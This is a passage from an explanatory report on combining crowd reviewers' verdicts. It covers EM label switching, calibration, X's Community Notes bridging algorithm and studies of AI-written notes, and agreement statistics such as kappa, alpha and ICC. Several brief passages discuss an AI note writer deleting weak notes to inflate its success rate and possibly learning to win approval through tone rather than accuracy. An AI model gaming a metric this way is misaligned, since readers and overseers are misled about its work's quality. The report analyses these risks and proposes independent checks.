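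A second solution, with every verdict reversed, always fits the data equally well. Statisticians call this label switching. For example, matching rates of 52%, 58% and 58% fit reviewers who are right 60%, 60% and 90% of the time, but they also fit reviewers who are right 40%, 40% and 10% of the time, because two people who are both wrong still give the same answer. Starting from the majority verdict usually prevents the reversal, as does a prior assumption that most reviewers beat chance, but both safeguards fail if most reviewers are wrong more often than right. Passonneau and Carpenter make a similar point about reviewers who deliberately give wrong answers: if there are too many of them, the model cannot tell which answers are true. Whitehill and colleagues ran GLAD from 50 random starting points and got almost the same accuracy every time. However, they assumed in every run that no reviewer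 was worse than chance, so the test could not have revealed a reversal.

A careless majority is a more ordinary danger. Suppose three of five reviewers skim each finding and go by whether it sounds plausible, so that they always vote alike and are right 60% of the time. The other two check the evidence separately and are each right 90% of the time. Because the skimmers are the majority on every finding, EM's first round estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the careful reviewers at 58%, which is how often they agree with the skimmers. Further rounds change nothing, and the verdicts are 60% accurate. A simple majority vote would be equally inaccurate, but EM also reports complete certainty and ranks the best reviewers last. Models that allow for dependent votes, which a later section discusses, try to correct this. Test questions would expose the problem quickly, because the skimmers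 would score about 60%.

The model also assumes that each finding has one true answer. Pullin and colleagues say they aim to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". An AI's claim that a post is misleading may not meet that condition. If most reviewers ask whether each sentence in the post is accurate and a few ask what impression the whole post leaves, the two groups will differ over posts that are literally true but deceptive. The model counts those differences as mistakes by the smaller group and gives that group's votes less weight on every post, including those where both groups judge the same thing.

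### Whether 90% confidence means 90%

All these methods give a probability with each verdict, which a project may use to decide which findings to accept and which to send to an expert. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are right. For example, verdicts given a 90% probability should be right 90% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested this on 39 datasets of human votes, all with reference answers. The tasks included image labelling, sentiment, the toxicity of online comments and other language tasks.

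They grouped verdicts by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The average gap was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid-Skene, 13.7 for GLAD and 12.0 for majority voting, where the stated confidence is the winning answer's share of the vote. Dawid-Skene and GLAD tended to be overconfident, so verdicts that either method gives 90% confidence will usually be right less than 90% of the time. Majority voting erred toward underconfidence. These gaps are averages over all levels of confidence and many kinds of task, so a project can't correct its own results by subtracting 14 points from every stated confidence.

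The running example shows why a vote share is too cautious. Three of five reviewers confirmed the finding, a share of 60%. But if each reviewer is right 70% of the time, those votes justify 70% confidence when true and false findings are equally common, and 90% when 80% of findings are true. Adding reviewers doesn't fix this. With a thousand of them, the majority's share would be near 70%, even though its verdict would almost always be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, in a very large crowd, vote shares are calibrated only if the reviewers are almost never wrong.

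They also prove that Bayes' rule gives calibrated probabilities if the model behind it is correct. Dawid-Skene's overconfidence therefore points to faulty assumptions or estimates. Dependent votes are a likely cause, since votes from five people with the same misconception are one piece of evidence but enter the model as five. Too few votes per reviewer would have a similar effect, because they can produce the estimates of exactly 0 or 1 described above. In the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more votes per item, Dawid-Skene's gap was only 5.4 points.

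The simplest correction they tested is temperature scaling, which adjusts every probability with a single number, T. For yes-or-no verdicts, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T set to 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so a stated 99% becomes 91%. The more likely answer stays the same, but fewer findings may pass a high threshold. Choosing T requires comparing stated probabilities with known answers on a separate set of items, so even a method that estimates reviewers' accuracy without an answer key needs one to check its confidence.

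Singer and colleagues propose averaging the probabilities from majority voting, Dawid-Skene and whichever method the project uses, then applying temperature scaling. Averaging is meant to make underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel. Across the 39 datasets, this cut the gap for majority voting from 12.0 to 8.5 points, while temperature scaling alone cut it to 10.6. For Dawid-Skene, temperature scaling alone worked better, with a gap of 5.9 points compared with 7.2 for the combined method.

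Neither correction is safe to apply without checking the result. The researchers also had eleven language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task human workers had done in one of the 39 datasets. The confidence of the human majority was off by about 17 points on average, and that of the language models' majority by about two. Both corrections increased the language models' error, to 8.5 points with averaging and to nearly 12 with temperature scaling alone.

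## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Methods that grade reviewers by how closely they agree with one another can go wrong when a large group shares a bias, because its members all look reliable. An alternative called bridging gives a finding little credit for support from like-minded reviewers and more for support from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers decide which notes the public sees.

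X began piloting the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta told its Oversight Board in *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) that it first built its own notes system on X's open-source algorithm and kept X's condition that people who have typically disagreed must agree that a note is helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers run AI systems that write notes. Each AI-written note is a finding because it claims that a post is misleading, and each volunteer's rating is a vote on that finding.

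### From a flagged post to a public note

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain how AI notes reach the raters. They run Community Notes, so they are measuring their own system. When users request a note on a post, or ask the platform's chatbot whether the post is true, it enters feeds that AI writers can read. The smallest feed contains the posts with the most demand for a note, about 430 a day, and the largest contains about 24,000 a day.

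A new AI writer must pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must get past a harassment filter, and a language model predicts whether raters will find them relevant and free of opinion. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

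Raters see purple text identifying the note as AI-generated. They can rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and add tags such as "note not needed". An algorithm then assigns the note one of three statuses. Helpful notes appear publicly beneath the post, and unhelpful ones do not. Most notes stay in the third status, "needs more ratings".

### How the algorithm discounts one-sided support

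The algorithm scores the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. The online explainer *Community Notes by X* describes a grid with a cell for every pairing of a rater and a note. Most cells are empty, because each person rates only a small fraction of the notes. A technique called matrix factorisation finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings in the filled cells, using this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

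Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept, iᵤ, is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The note intercept, iₙ, is high for notes that get better ratings than the other terms predict. The last term multiplies a factor for the rater by a factor for the note. It is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't.

The algorithm estimates the factors from past ratings, so nobody has to record the raters' politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the rater factor closely follows political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning raters.

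In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.5, every rater intercept is zero, and the rater factor is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Two notes each get 18 "helpful" ratings and 2 "not helpful" ratings.

| Illustrative calculation | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0 of 2 say helpful | 18 of 18 say helpful | 0 | 0.5 |
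| Note B | 9 of 10 say helpful | 9 of 10 say helpful | 0.4 | 0 |

A majority count would treat the notes alike. For note A, however, a factor of 0.5 explains every rating, because the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the right and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the left. The intercept has nothing left to explain, so another hundred right-leaning supporters would not raise it. For note B, both sides give an average rating of 0.9. A nonzero factor would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other, so the intercept has to rise instead.

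The algorithm uses the note intercept as a helpfulness score and compares it with a threshold. As of 2024, a note gained helpful status when its score reached 0.40 and lost it if the score fell below 0.39. X publishes its scoring code and documentation, and updates to the code can change these thresholds.

The algorithm also pulls every note intercept towards zero. As Li and Bakker explain, the pull stays the same however many ratings a note has, so it lowers the scores of notes with few ratings the most. Suppose the pull has the same effect as two extra ratings at the overall mean of 0.5. Five unanimous "helpful" ratings from a balanced group would then give a score of 0.36, and ten would give 0.42. Note B's score would drop from 0.40 to 0.36, just below the threshold.

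The pull also matters when only one side has rated a note. If 20 right-leaning raters call it helpful and nobody on the left has seen it, a high intercept and a high factor fit the ratings equally well. If the pull on intercepts is five times as strong as the pull on factors, the algorithm attributes most of the support to viewpoint, and the intercept is only about 0.08. The note might well appeal to the left, but there are no ratings yet to show that.

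Miller and colleagues report that a note also effectively needs at least ten ratings to be classed as helpful and five to be classed as unhelpful. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the US think tank R Street Institute, describes a further filter, FIRM_REJECT, that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. Such a note can keep the status "needs more ratings" even when it has dozens of ratings, most of them favourable.

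This method suits a project where the main risk is partisan voting and people rate enough items to reveal their leanings. It would help little with five strangers checking 100 findings about datasets and proofs, because they would cast too few votes to estimate a factor reliably. And if all five misunderstood the same proof, there would be no opposing group to object.

### Why two studies of AI notes seem to conflict

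Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they compared its notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Altogether, 42,521 raters gave the notes 108,169 ratings. Of the AI notes, 13.07% became public, compared with 18.02% of the human ones.

The AI notes were at a disadvantage, however, because X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, whereas people can write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note 51, so the pull towards zero lowered the AI notes' scores more.

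Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, using a statistical model that accounts for raters' politics and for differences between individual raters and notes. Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored 0.104 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 90% of their ratings of an AI note were "helpful", compared with 77% for a human note. The figures were 80% and 68% among left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters.

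People choose which notes to rate, so the two kinds of note may have attracted different raters. The researchers therefore kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran the scoring algorithm. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Because each note had so few ratings, only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes reached the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance.

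Other comparisons suggest that the AI's advantage is small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. When Li and Bakker compared the platform's scores and gave each post equal weight, the AI note scored higher only 46% of the time. These results suggest that raters found this AI writer's notes at least about as acceptable as human ones, but the evidence that they were better is weaker.

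R Street Institute analysed all 423,915 notes written on X between September 2025 and March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI notes did better in a later period.

| Source | Period | Human notes in the comparison | AI notes made public | Human notes made public |
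|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Notes on posts that one AI writer also covered | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | Sept 2025 to March 2026 | All human notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Feb to May 2026 | All except collaborative notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Much of the conflict comes from which human notes are compared with AI notes. People can write about any post, including ones that few people will see, while AI writers get posts that users have already flagged, which tend to have large audiences and therefore more potential raters. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI covered, human notes became public about twice as often as they did across the whole platform.

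This can reverse the result. Suppose, for example, that 20% of human notes and 16% of AI notes on widely seen posts become public, but only 6% of human notes on little-seen posts do. If the AI writes only about widely seen posts and 80% of human notes are about little-seen ones, the overall rates are 16% for the AI and 8.8% for people. The AI appears almost twice as successful, although people do better on the posts that both cover.

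The AI notes also came from different sources. Li and Bakker tested one AI writer, while R Street Institute combined notes from 24 accounts whose quality varied widely. Li and Bakker refer readers to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a descriptive analysis of all the AI writers.

### Counting only notes with a verdict

The R Street Institute argues that display rates understate quality because they count notes awaiting enough ratings as failures. It proposes a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated helpful among those rated either helpful or unhelpful. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

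The same calculation on Li and Bakker's figures gives about 92% for AI notes and 81% for human ones. Their AI notes became public less often than the human notes but were also much less likely to get an unhelpful verdict (1.1% against 4.1%). So in both studies, AI notes did better among notes that received a verdict.

But that leaves out most notes, since R Street Institute's percentages imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had a verdict. The rest include well-written notes that few people saw and notes that one political side disliked. R Street Institute suggests that directing raters to notes by the most successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections that users see. This would work only if the notes without verdicts are about as good as those with them, which the data do not show.

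A writer can also raise its verdict success rate by deleting weak notes before they get a verdict, without writing better ones. A writer with 18 helpful notes and eight unhelpful ones has a success rate of 69%. If it had deleted six of the unhelpful notes in time, its rate would be 90%. Miller and colleagues' AI writer does delete notes that seem likely to fail, although X still counts the deleted notes when it calculates the quota.

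Li and Bakker took another approach to missing ratings and compared only notes with at least 30 ratings. The AI's disadvantage in display rate disappeared: 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes became public. This comparison is also selective, since it keeps 42% of the AI notes and 64% of the human ones. When they instead compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the rates were 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes, again too close to show a difference.

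### More notes than people can rate

The share of Community Notes written by AI has risen quickly. R Street Institute found that it grew from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, estimated that AI writers produced 11% of helpful notes in December and about 18% in early January. By May, Indicator was reporting that eight bots wrote half of all notes.

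The most detailed recent figures come from Miller and colleagues, who measured four weeks in June 2026. Their own AI, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones. Of the posts with a helpful note, 59% had one written by an AI, counting all AI writers, and 42% had no human-written note. They also report that people and AI together produced 86% more helpful notes per day in September 2026 than just before AI writers joined.

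It is less clear whether AI writers discourage people from contributing. R Street Institute found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during its study, and concluded that AI notes added to human notes rather than replacing them. Indicator reports that the programme is in gentle decline, which the AI notes partly hide, and suggests that these notes may weaken people's motivation to write.

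The supply of raters limits both kinds of note. In June, 54% of the notes awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so they had effectively no chance of becoming public. An AI can write hundreds more notes a day, but each one needs volunteers to read it.

The Community Writer is designed to save raters' time in two main ways. Before a note is written, a model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and skips most of the others. After publication, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. The Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes with 22% of all ratings. R Street Institute's earlier analysis also found that AI notes needed fewer ratings, with 304 for every public note compared with 908 for human notes.

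The savings have a drawback, because the AI misses some posts that deserve a note. The largest feed contained 73% of the posts that received a helpful human-written note, but only 56% remained after the first model screened them. Li and Bakker's AI writer classified 29% of the posts it retrieved as not needing a note, but people later wrote helpful notes on about 8% of those.

### Notes that people and an AI revise together

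In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. A contributor with a good note-writing record flags a post, and an AI drafts a note. Raters judge the draft and can suggest changes, which the AI may use in a new version. A note's status becomes final after two weeks without changes.

De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The final versions scored higher on average than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged the note's main claim were associated with some of the largest gains. However, this part of the analysis covered only 285 revisions, and the raters often differed between versions.

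Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, far below the rates for other AI notes and human notes. A likely reason is that they received too few ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the evidence from earlier ratings forward to each revision.

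The people who rated collaborative notes were also more active, having cast 936 ratings each on average compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their political leanings were more polarised. Agreement between the two sides is harder to reach when fewer people are near the middle. The posts may have been harder too, since 76.5% of those with a collaborative note had no other note. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that people and an AI write worse notes together than they do separately.

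### The AI label and the meaning of "helpful"

Because X labels AI notes, a rating may reflect what someone thinks of AI as well as the note itself. About 5% of the suggestions on collaborative notes objected to using AI at all. Other raters may trust a labelled note more. Li and Bakker compared labelled AI notes with human ones, so their results include any effect of the label. Hiding the label from a random half of raters would measure that effect.

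A bigger limitation is that raters judge whether a note is helpful rather than whether it is true, and an accurate note can be unnecessary. Among the less favourable ratings in Li and Bakker's study, raters tagged AI notes as "not needed" more often than human ones (37% against 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They were less likely to tag AI notes as biased or poorly sourced, but tagged them as incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%). The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie more in sourcing and tone than in factual accuracy.

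An accurate note can also go unpublished because one side dislikes it. R Street Institute found that only 5.7% of human notes on political topics became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes overall. Some of the unpublished political notes may have been poor, but the algorithm would also hold back a true note if only one side accepted it. A false note can be published if both sides share a misconception.

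Organised voting can affect the result too. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that a note refuting an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy gained helpful status within about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals.

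Even a note that never becomes public can mislead people. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written draft that wrongly claimed a video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X's system never approved the draft, but raters could see it, and screenshots spread until Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

Direct checks of accuracy are rarer than studies of ratings. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. That result is encouraging, but it covers one subject and predates AI writers. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw promise in community-based checking but also pointed to uneven quality, risks of bias and slow publication.

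The Community Writer's design makes independent checks more important. Its developers trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. This training should make the notes more accurate if raters reward accuracy. But if raters mainly respond to a neutral tone and familiar sources, it could teach the AI to produce those qualities whether or not the claim is right. Helpfulness scores would rise in both cases. Experts could tell which was happening by checking a random sample of public AI notes against the evidence, without seeing the ratings.

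## How agreement scores are calculated

Community Notes uses agreement between raters to decide what to publish. Most crowd projects instead calculate agreement after voting and report it as a score for how often reviewers gave the same answers. The calculation usually starts with raw agreement, the proportion of pairs of votes on the same finding that match. Most scores then adjust for matches expected by chance.

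Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 findings, with these invented results.

| Illustrative votes | Reviewer B confirms | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A confirms | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 findings, so raw agreement is 0.80. With more than two reviewers, "raw agreement" can mean different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the share of items on which all annotators agree, which is much stricter than the share of reviewer pairs that agree. In the running example, an average of 58% of reviewer pairs agree, but all five reviewers agree on only 17% of findings.

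### Cohen's kappa for two reviewers

Both reviewers in the table confirm 70% of the findings. If they had picked their answers at random at that rate, without reading anything, they would both confirm 49% of findings (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Their expected agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa compares this with the agreement they actually reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

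Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. The reviewers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than random voting would produce, and a negative value means less.

Jacob Cohen published this version in 1960. It calculates expected agreement from each reviewer's own rate of confirming, so kappa can rise because one reviewer is more lenient than the other. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements A confirms and B rejects, so that A confirms 80 findings and B confirms 60. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but expected agreement falls to 0.56 and kappa rises to 0.55. Scott's pi, a slightly older measure, applies the average rate of 70% to both reviewers and stays at 0.52.

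Cohen's kappa also requires the same two people to judge every finding. If a platform sends each finding to whichever two workers are free, "reviewer A" can be a different person each time, and which worker gets that label is arbitrary. Swapping the two workers' labels on half of the disputed findings would lower kappa from 0.55 to 0.52, even though nobody changed their vote.

### Fleiss' kappa for larger panels

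Fleiss' kappa works for panels of any size, as long as every finding gets the same number of votes. Different people can vote on each finding. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) points out that, despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Here is an invented example with four findings, each with five votes and therefore ten pairs of votes.

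| Illustrative votes | Confirm | Reject | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Finding 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Finding 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| Finding 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 30 of 40 |

Observed agreement is 30/40, or 0.75. Since 60% of all the votes are confirmations, expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.23/0.48, or 0.48. When there are more than two possible answers, the calculation is the same. If nⱼ of a finding's n votes choose answer j, its share of matching pairs is

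Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

and expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each answer across all findings.

In the running example, 62% of votes are confirmations, so expected agreement is about 0.53. Observed agreement is 0.58, so Fleiss' kappa is only about 0.11, even though a majority vote of these reviewers is right on 84% of findings.

### Krippendorff's alpha and missing votes

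Alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the two-reviewer table, observed disagreement is 0.20. Expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn at random from all 200, without putting the first one back, would differ. With 140 votes to confirm and 60 to reject, that chance is 2 × 140 × 60 / (200 × 199), or 0.422. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422, or 0.53.

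Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa calculate chance agreement as if the first vote were put back before the second is drawn. The difference matters only in small datasets. Alpha is 0.002 higher than these scores for the 200 votes above, but for the 20 votes in the five-reviewer table it is 0.51 rather than 0.48. When two reviewers judge every item, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. If reviewer A is the lenient one, as in the earlier example, Cohen's kappa is 0.55 while alpha remains 0.53.

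Alpha's main practical advantage is that it can handle missing votes. It gives each finding a weight equal to the number of votes it received, and leaves out any finding with a single vote because there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose two reviewers skip finding 3 in the five-reviewer table, leaving two confirmations and one rejection, and the project adds a fifth finding that gets only one vote. The fifth finding drops out, which leaves 18 votes:

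- In finding 2, 40% of the pairs disagree, with a weight of 5. In finding 3, two-thirds of them disagree, with a weight of 3. The other two findings have no disagreement. The weighted average is (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.667) / 18, or 0.222.
- The 18 votes include 11 confirmations and 7 rejections, so expected disagreement is 2 × 11 × 7 / (18 × 17), or 0.503.
- Alpha is 1 − 0.222/0.503, or 0.56.

To calculate Fleiss' kappa, the project would have to delete finding 3. Zapf and colleagues tested the effect of such deletions in simulations. In one, five raters gave yes-or-no answers on 100 items. With 10% of the votes missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa were both accurate to within 1%. With half the votes missing, alpha was still that accurate, but Fleiss' kappa was about 26% too low on average, which is unsurprising because only about three of the 100 items would still have all five votes.

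However, the researchers removed those votes at random. Real reviewers may skip the findings they are unsure about, which can make agreement look higher than if everybody had answered, and alpha doesn't correct for this.

### Severity scores and other ordered scales

The calculations so far treat two answers as either the same or different. That suits severity scores poorly, because a 3 and a 4 are closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, divides the average penalty by the average expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the squared distance, so a two-point gap carries four times the penalty of a one-point gap.

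Alpha can also use penalties. For scores with equal steps, the penalty is the squared difference. For grades that have an order but no fixed spacing, it depends on how many votes fall between the two grades. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers rate 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five grades are treated as unrelated categories, 0.815 if they are ordered and 0.849 if the steps are equal. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring grades. A project should choose the version that fits its scale before seeing which one gives the highest score.

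The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), another common measure for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out a model in which each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + reviewer effect + random error

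The item effect is how severe a bug is compared with the others, and the reviewer effect is how harsh or lenient the reviewer is. In the example from the first section, one reviewer scored three bugs 1, 2 and 3, and the other scored them 2, 3 and 4. The estimated variance is 1 between bugs, 0.5 between reviewers and 0 for error. The absolute-agreement ICC divides the variance between bugs by the total, giving 1/1.5, or 0.67. The consistency ICC leaves out the variance between reviewers and gives 1. A team that only wants to know which bug to fix first needs consistency, but a team that plans to fix every bug scored 3 or higher needs absolute agreement, because it would fix one bug using the first reviewer's scores and two using the second's.

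Three bugs are far too few for a real estimate, but they show how much the choice of formula can matter.

| Measure, applied to the same six scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.18 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, equal steps | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.57 |
| ICC, one-way | 0.60 |
| ICC, two-way, absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| ICC, two-way, consistency | 1.00 |

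The one-way ICC is for projects in which different people score each item. It counts differences in leniency as random error because the two can't be separated in such data. When the same people score everything, *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all three versions. If they are nearly equal, the reviewers have no systematic bias relative to one another. If the consistency ICC exceeds the absolute-agreement ICC, as it does here, some reviewers score systematically higher than others, and the one-way ICC is misleading.

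An ICC can also describe the reliability of either one person's scores or a panel's average scores. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where annotators graded from 0 to 4, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, while the ICC for the panel's average grade was 0.802. These figures are consistent because averaging cancels out some of the individual error. If one score has a reliability of r, the average of k scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so 0.571 for a single score becomes 0.80 for a panel of three. The higher figure is relevant if the project will use only the averages, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust a single grade.

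*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) reduces the choice of ICC to four questions. Do the same reviewers score everything? Do they represent a larger population of reviewers? Does the project need the reliability of one score or of an average? Does it need consistency or absolute agreement? Projects should report the answers in words, because the usual abbreviations don't cover every case. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC, and only six have a short name such as ICC(2,1).

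### Other definitions of chance

When nearly all votes are the same, expected agreement is so high that kappa can be low even if reviewers rarely disagree. Some researchers therefore calculate expected agreement differently.

Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance, so expected agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 0.5. For the two-reviewer table, this gives (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.60. With two possible answers, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to the raw figure. In this case it is identical to the measure S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954. With six possible answers, S sets expected agreement at one in six.

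The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another measure, AC1. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) objects that kappa calculates expected agreement as if every vote were random, when at most a small portion may be guesses. If p is the overall share of votes to confirm, AC1 sets expected agreement on a yes-or-no question at 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the votes divide evenly, as they would if everybody guessed, and approaches zero as they become one-sided. For questions with q possible answers, the formula is Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (q − 1), where pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j.

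| Measure | Expected agreement in the two-reviewer table | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | No correction | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.578 | 0.53 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

AC1 can be far too high when reviewers are careless. Suppose two people each confirm 90% of findings at random without reading them. Their votes match 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0, a PABAK of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 counts most of their agreement as real because its formula assumes that guessers would divide their votes more evenly.

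On one yes-or-no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Annotators who said "yes" at random at that same rate would score about 0.74 on AC1, so 0.846 is less impressive than it looks. Kappa is more informative here because it shows that annotators agreed on which items deserved a "yes" more often than random voting would explain. Reporting raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside either measure lets readers estimate how much agreement to expect from chance.

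### Matching the measure to the project

The table combines the advice in Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, with that of James and Geijer and colleagues.

| Reviewers per finding | Panel | Missing votes | Type of answer | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Same people throughout | No | Yes/no or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two | Same people throughout | No | Ordered grades | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
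| Two | Changing | No | Yes/no or unordered categories | Scott's pi or nominal alpha |
| Three or more, same number each time | Fixed or changing | No | Yes/no or unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha |
| Three or more, same number each time | Fixed or changing | No | Ordered grades | Ordinal alpha |
| Two or more | Same people throughout | No | Numerical scores | Two-way ICC |
| Two or more | Changing | No | Numerical scores | One-way ICC or interval alpha |
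| Number varies | Fixed or changing | Yes | Any | Alpha, with the penalty that suits the scale |

Alpha is usually the safest choice for a typical crowd project, in which workers come and go and some findings get fewer votes than planned. AC1 also works with changing panels and missing votes, but the caution above applies to it.

The sources disagree about using Fleiss' kappa when the same people judge every item. Caban accepts it, while Geijer and colleagues reserve it for reviewers drawn at random from a larger group. A fixed panel can instead use Conger's kappa, which accounts for how often each person gives each answer. The choice may make little difference. For Krippendorff's example with missing ratings, Gwet calculated a Conger's kappa of 0.763, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.761, an alpha of 0.743 and an AC1 of 0.775.

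Many projects report no chance-corrected score. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave none. He picked papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion across the field could be lower. To check his classifications, he had three language models repeat them. The four sets of answers matched well on which measure each paper reported (alpha 0.83), but much less well on whether that measure suited the study (alpha 0.54). His estimate that 80% of the papers had a missing, unsuitable or incompletely reported measure is therefore less certain than his count of 26.

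### Confidence intervals from resampled findings

An agreement score based on 100 findings would probably have been somewhat different with another 100. The bootstrap estimates how different by treating the findings already reviewed as a stand-in for all the findings the project might have reviewed. Zapf and colleagues describe the procedure, which for 100 findings works like this:

1. Draw 100 findings at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear more than once and others not at all. Each finding brings all its votes with it.
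2. Calculate the agreement score for this new set.
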